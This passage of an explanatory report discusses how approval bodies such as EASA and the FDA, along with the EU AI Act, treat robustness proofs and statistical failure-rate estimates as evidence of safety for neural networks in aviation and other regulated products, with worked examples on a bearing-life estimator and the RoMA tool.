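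Monitoring can cause false alarms because sensor noise can look like an error in the physics. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the response to real errors. The backup controller also needs its own safety case, because otherwise the system switches from one unproved controller to another.

Camera images are harder to monitor than simple physical states. To check whether the proof covers a new image, software could search for the closest image the generator can produce, but it would have to solve an optimisation problem for every frame. A faster detector of unusual images could keep up with the camera, though it may miss an image the proof doesn't cover. An aircraft taxiing at five metres per second can brake when the monitor raises an alarm, so frequent false alarms do little more than delay it. A drone in the air has no such easy backup, so its engineers need stronger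 evidence about the physics before they rely on the proof.

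## What do approval bodies accept robustness results as evidence for?

Before an aircraft part, a medical device or a new car model goes into service, its developer usually has to convince an approval body that it is safe. A test or proof about a neural network can serve as evidence of safety, but only as part of a longer argument. The developer states a requirement, describes the operating domain where it applies, produces a test result or proof, and explains why it shows that the system meets the requirement throughout that domain.

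Suppose a network estimates how many hours a bearing will last. A safety assessment shows that an estimate more than 20 hours too high could leave a worn bearing in service. The sensors' maker guarantees readings within 5%, and engineers allow sensor errors to account for up to 15 of those 20 hours. A verifier proves, for each of 1,000 recorded bearing states, that sensor errors of up to 5% never raise the estimate by more than 15 hours. The approval body can still ask why those states represent the whole fleet, and how the developer knows that an ageing sensor stays within 5%. The proof doesn't cover either point, so the developer also needs data about the fleet and the sensors.

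### What aviation guidance asks for

Developers of ordinary aircraft software trace the code to written requirements and run tests until they have exercised all of it. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) explains that this fails for a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and tests can easily exercise the whole network without revealing unintended behaviour.

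The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", a set of objectives for a network's data, training and verification. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on AI, names stability or robustness in three objectives for the trained network:

- LM-11 asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, meaning whether small changes in the training data would produce a very different network.
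- LM-12 asks the developer to verify the trained network's stability over its whole operating domain.
- LM-13 asks the developer to verify the trained network's robustness in adverse conditions.

Other objectives repeat the stability and robustness checks on the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, where rounding errors can change the output.

EASA uses "stability" to mean local robustness, where small changes to a trained network's input cause only small changes to its output. It uses "robustness" to mean acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions, which Cofer places near the boundary of the operating domain. A proof that 5% sensor errors are harmless is therefore evidence for LM-12, the stability objective. For LM-13, the robustness objective, the developer also needs evidence about conditions such as extreme cold or a failing sensor.

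It is less clear whether EASA expects a proof. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a large input space. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) read the guidance as favouring formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software or a model. But Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists "robustness testing" among the evidence it has in mind. A developer could propose either proofs or test results and would have to persuade EASA that they are enough.

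Much of the framework is still in draft. The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. EASA has also started writing rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that requirements for specific areas of aviation are planned. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE set a target of 30 June 2026, but June workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, give the end of the year.

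| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August | Draft guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published for consultation on 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for the end of 2026 | Voluntary industry standard |
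| US roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 | Plan for future work |

The last document is a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. The roadmap recommends starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes networks that are fixed before approval from those that keep learning in service. A robustness proof suits fixed networks much better, because any change to the weights can invalidate it.

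### A network that estimates a bearing's remaining life

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a case like the bearing example in their joint report of April 2023 on formal methods, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment to support maintenance decisions on the ground. Collins also entered three versions of such a network in the verification competition. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that the versions differ in number of filters and input size, and that each comes with three types of property to verify.

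A toy estimator shows what the three types mean. Let v be a vibration reading and t a temperature reading, both scaled so that 1 is typical, and let the remaining life in hours be

f(v, t) = ReLU(500 − 200v − 100t)

At v = 1 and t = 1, the estimate is 200 hours.

A robustness property limits how far the estimate may move when some inputs change. In the Collins benchmark, between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a general form of this property and illustrates it with a 5% change. If l(x) and u(x) are the lowest and highest acceptable estimates for a measured state x, the property is

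max over z near x of max( f(z) − u(x), l(x) − f(z) ) ≤ 0

In the toy estimator, 5% errors in both readings move the estimate by at most 10 + 5 = 15 hours, so a limit of 15 hours holds. With 40% errors, the estimate can move by 120 hours. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a real 40% rise in vibration should shorten the estimate. Proving a limit for changes larger than the sensors' known errors is harder, and the proof may show that the network responds too little to real changes.

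A monotonicity property requires that when a sign of wear gets worse and nothing else changes, the estimated life must not rise:

f(x′) ≤ f(x) if x′ differs from x only by a higher wear reading

The toy estimator has this property everywhere, because both readings have negative weights. In a trained network, one indicator can affect the output through many neurons with different signs, so a verifier has to check whether the property holds. If the verifier starts from one recorded state, f(x) is a known number and the check resembles the robustness check. To cover every pair of states, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network whose inputs are linked. The competition's old file format could not express a property of two copies, as Ladner and colleagues explain, but the version released in 2026 can.

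An if-then property sets a range for the output over a whole region of inputs. For example, if v is between 1.5 and 2 and t is between 1 and 1.5, the remaining life must be at most 100 hours. The toy estimator only just satisfies this, since its highest value in the region is 500 − 300 − 100 = 100. The region can be much larger than the area around one recorded state, which usually makes the property harder to prove but more useful to an approval body. The property corresponds to a maintenance rule that an engineer could have written without seeing the network.

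EASA reports that the demonstrations gave "concrete evidence" that formal methods, supported by statistics, can help check a network's stability, robustness, intended behaviour and data quality. The project's main conclusion for approval was that some formal methods could serve as a means of compliance (a way to show that a product meets a requirement) for a set of EASA's objectives. The report recommends no particular tool and notes that the tools need to scale better to networks with many inputs. The project was a research partnership about an estimator used on the ground, so it indicates what EASA might accept but sets no precedent for approving a flight-critical network.

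These properties would not show that the estimates are accurate either. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, built an estimator for jet engines from readable rules instead of a neural network. By design, more estimated damage can never lengthen the estimate of remaining life. When they left one fault type at a time out of the training data, the typical error was about 10 to 13 flights for most fault types but almost 20 for faults in the fan alone. The sensor averages did not reveal fan damage well, so the estimated damage rose only part of the way and the estimated life stayed too high as the engine approached failure. Monotonicity did not prevent this error. To rule it out, a developer would have to show that the sensors can detect each kind of fault.

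### Which networks could pass first

Aviation grades software by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Cofer proposes two starting points. At level D, where a failure has only minor effects, developers could test the network as a black box and document its operating domain, data and basic design. At higher levels, they could begin with networks that have a few numerical inputs with known ranges. They would have to demonstrate generalisation (acceptable behaviour on inputs between the training examples), stability and robustness, and justify the claim that the network does nothing unintended. Cofer accepts formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing as justification for that claim, so a proof is optional even at level A.

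In 2023 Cofer thought that complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet these objectives. Christensen and colleagues cite later progress: developers have fitted some networks, including one that classifies runway signs, into conventional processes up to level C, the middle of the scale.

Cofer also describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network that shows how verification results could be used in an approval. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The first result is evidence that the network meets a requirement, while the second means that the developer has to retrain the network, narrow its operating domain or add protection around it. In a separate demonstration, Collins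 added protection by running a conventional backup planner beside the neural one, with software that predicts both flight paths and chooses between them. The safety argument can then rest mainly on the backup and the selection software, which developers can check by established methods.

An approval body also has to trust the verifier. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. Otherwise, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. Aviation already treats ordinary software-checking tools in much the same way. Because verifiers can be wrong, a developer who relies on one should expect to provide proofs that a second program can check.

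### Binding duties elsewhere

Outside aviation, the clearest legal duty is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article specifically names adversarial examples and requires measures against them where appropriate. Two international documents offer voluntary methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI.

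| Text | Force | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems once it applies | Names no method |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | Formal proof |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | A safety argument that can combine several kinds of evidence |
| FDA draft guidance | Non-binding | Mainly tests on representative data |

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and to test high-risk systems against them. Statistical evidence suits this requirement, though the Act sets no numerical threshold itself. The Act does not require a proof, but a developer could still use one to support a claim of appropriate robustness.

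The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The current consolidated text will show whether the dates have changed.

The Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, so Article 15 could apply directly to a neural network that helps run a power grid. Aircraft and cars stay under their own approval laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account, so EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

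The same term can have different meanings in different standards. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) aimed to align the agency's definitions with those of the ISO/IEC 24029 series. It also lists empirical, statistical and formal methods as approaches to robustness. Following a voluntary standard can make it easier to persuade an approval body, but doesn't by itself prove that a product complies with the law.

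For medical devices, the FDA's draft guidance recommends that developers report performance on data that represent the intended patients, including relevant subgroups, and plan for changes after release. These recommendations fit the evidence from scan reconstruction, where a new scanner can cause larger errors than a small perturbation does. The draft also lists deliberately altered inputs among the security threats to consider. Its recommendations are not binding, but US law separately requires makers of internet-connected devices to give the FDA a plan for handling security vulnerabilities.

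### A proof of every case or an estimate of the failure rate

Formal and statistical evidence support different claims. With S again standing for the inputs that a proof covers, A for the acceptable outputs, and D for an assumed probability distribution of inputs in use, the two claims are

proof: f(x) lies in A for every x in S

statistics: the probability that f(x) lies outside A, for x drawn from D, is at most δ

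The statistical claim also comes with a confidence level, such as 95%, because the sample may have been lucky.

Suppose a network has five inputs and fails only in a region that spans 1% of each input's range. If inputs are spread evenly and independently, the failure rate is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. A million random tests have a one in 10,000 chance of finding the region. A verifier that covers the whole range would either find it or return an inconclusive result. An approval body might reasonably accept a failure rate of one in 10 billion, unless an attacker can choose the inputs.

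In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing approval on a statistical estimate of a system's failure probability. They argue that no major law or framework gives a number for acceptable risk or a technical way to check that a system meets it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA then estimate whether the system meets that limit. The authority's choice is a value judgment with legal consequences, and separating it from the measurement makes it easier to see who is responsible for each.

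RoMA makes many randomly changed copies of one input, keeping each change within a fixed limit. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, rescales them if they do not, and uses the distribution to calculate how often the confidence would cross a threshold.

Assuming a curve for the distribution can produce very small failure probabilities from few samples. Suppose the highest wrong confidence averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50, six standard deviations above the average. Under a normal curve, the chance of crossing the threshold is about one in a billion. A logistic curve with the same average and standard deviation looks similar near the middle, but under it the chance is about one in 53,000. A few thousand samples almost never include a value that high,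 so they can't show which curve is right near the threshold. Without an assumed curve, it would take about three billion tests with no failures to support a rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence.

The second tool, gRoMA, averages RoMA's results over many starting inputs of one category and adds an error bound. For results between 0 and 1, the bound (Hoeffding's inequality) is

probability that the average is off by t or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

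About 18,400 inputs are enough to estimate the average failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within one in a billion would take almost two billion billion inputs. The error bound accounts for the chance that the starting inputs are unrepresentative, but not for errors in RoMA's curve. The average can also be low even when some inputs fail often. If one input in 1,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is only 0.05%.

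In the tests that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimates for the small collision-avoidance networks were within 1% of an exact count and took less than 16 minutes. The exact method, which divides the inputs into regions until each one is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, took hours. These results are good evidence that RoMA can measure the rates of fairly common failures, but little evidence that it can measure rates near one in a billion.

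Levy and Perl take that figure from aviation, where a safety-critical function as a whole, including any backups, may fail at most once in a billion hours. DO-178C, the standard for ordinary aircraft software, requires stricter development for more critical functions but assigns no failure rate to the software itself. A numerical certificate for a neural network would therefore be a new kind of evidence even in aviation. It would also need to be converted from failures per input to failures per hour. If a network makes one decision per second and any wrong decision causes a failure, one failure in a billion hours allows about one wrong decision in 3.6 trillion.

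Levy and Perl also overstate the size limit on formal methods, which they put at a few thousand neurons. The winner of the 2026 competition proved properties of a far larger image network, although each proof covered only small changes to one image. Levy and Perl's other objection is that verifiers need the network's weights, which companies often keep secret. This is a problem for an outside auditor but not for a developer, who can run the verifier and submit a proof for the authority to check.

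RoMA's statistical certificate is based on random changes to inputs, and Levy and Perl say that it does not measure vulnerability to deliberate attacks. A developer could use it to support a claim about ordinary faults, but would need other evidence for the measures against adversarial examples in Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

Statistical evidence is most practical when other methods also check the result. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers from Airbus and Spanish institutions, sets out a ten-step validation process for a network that predicts six ways part of an aircraft's structure could fail. The network has 26 inputs, and testing every combination of just ten values for each would take 10²⁶ tests, so developers have to choose which conditions to sample. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft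 Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical validation to fatigue estimates for 38 places on an aircraft's wing. It presents the network as a complement to conventional simulations, so an undetected error could do less harm.

Proof and sampling can also be combined. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* describes work at Collins on proving a limit on a network's error for inputs it did not see in training, which developers usually estimate statistically. Another way to combine them is to have a verifier prove a requirement in regions that contain 99.9% of expected flight conditions. The failure rate is then at most 0.1%, even if the network fails everywhere else. The 99.9% is estimated from recorded flights, so developers have to re-estimate it if the aircraft starts flying different routes. A rate of 0.1%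 is far too high for a critical function, so the developer would need a backup system for the remaining conditions and a reliable way to detect them.
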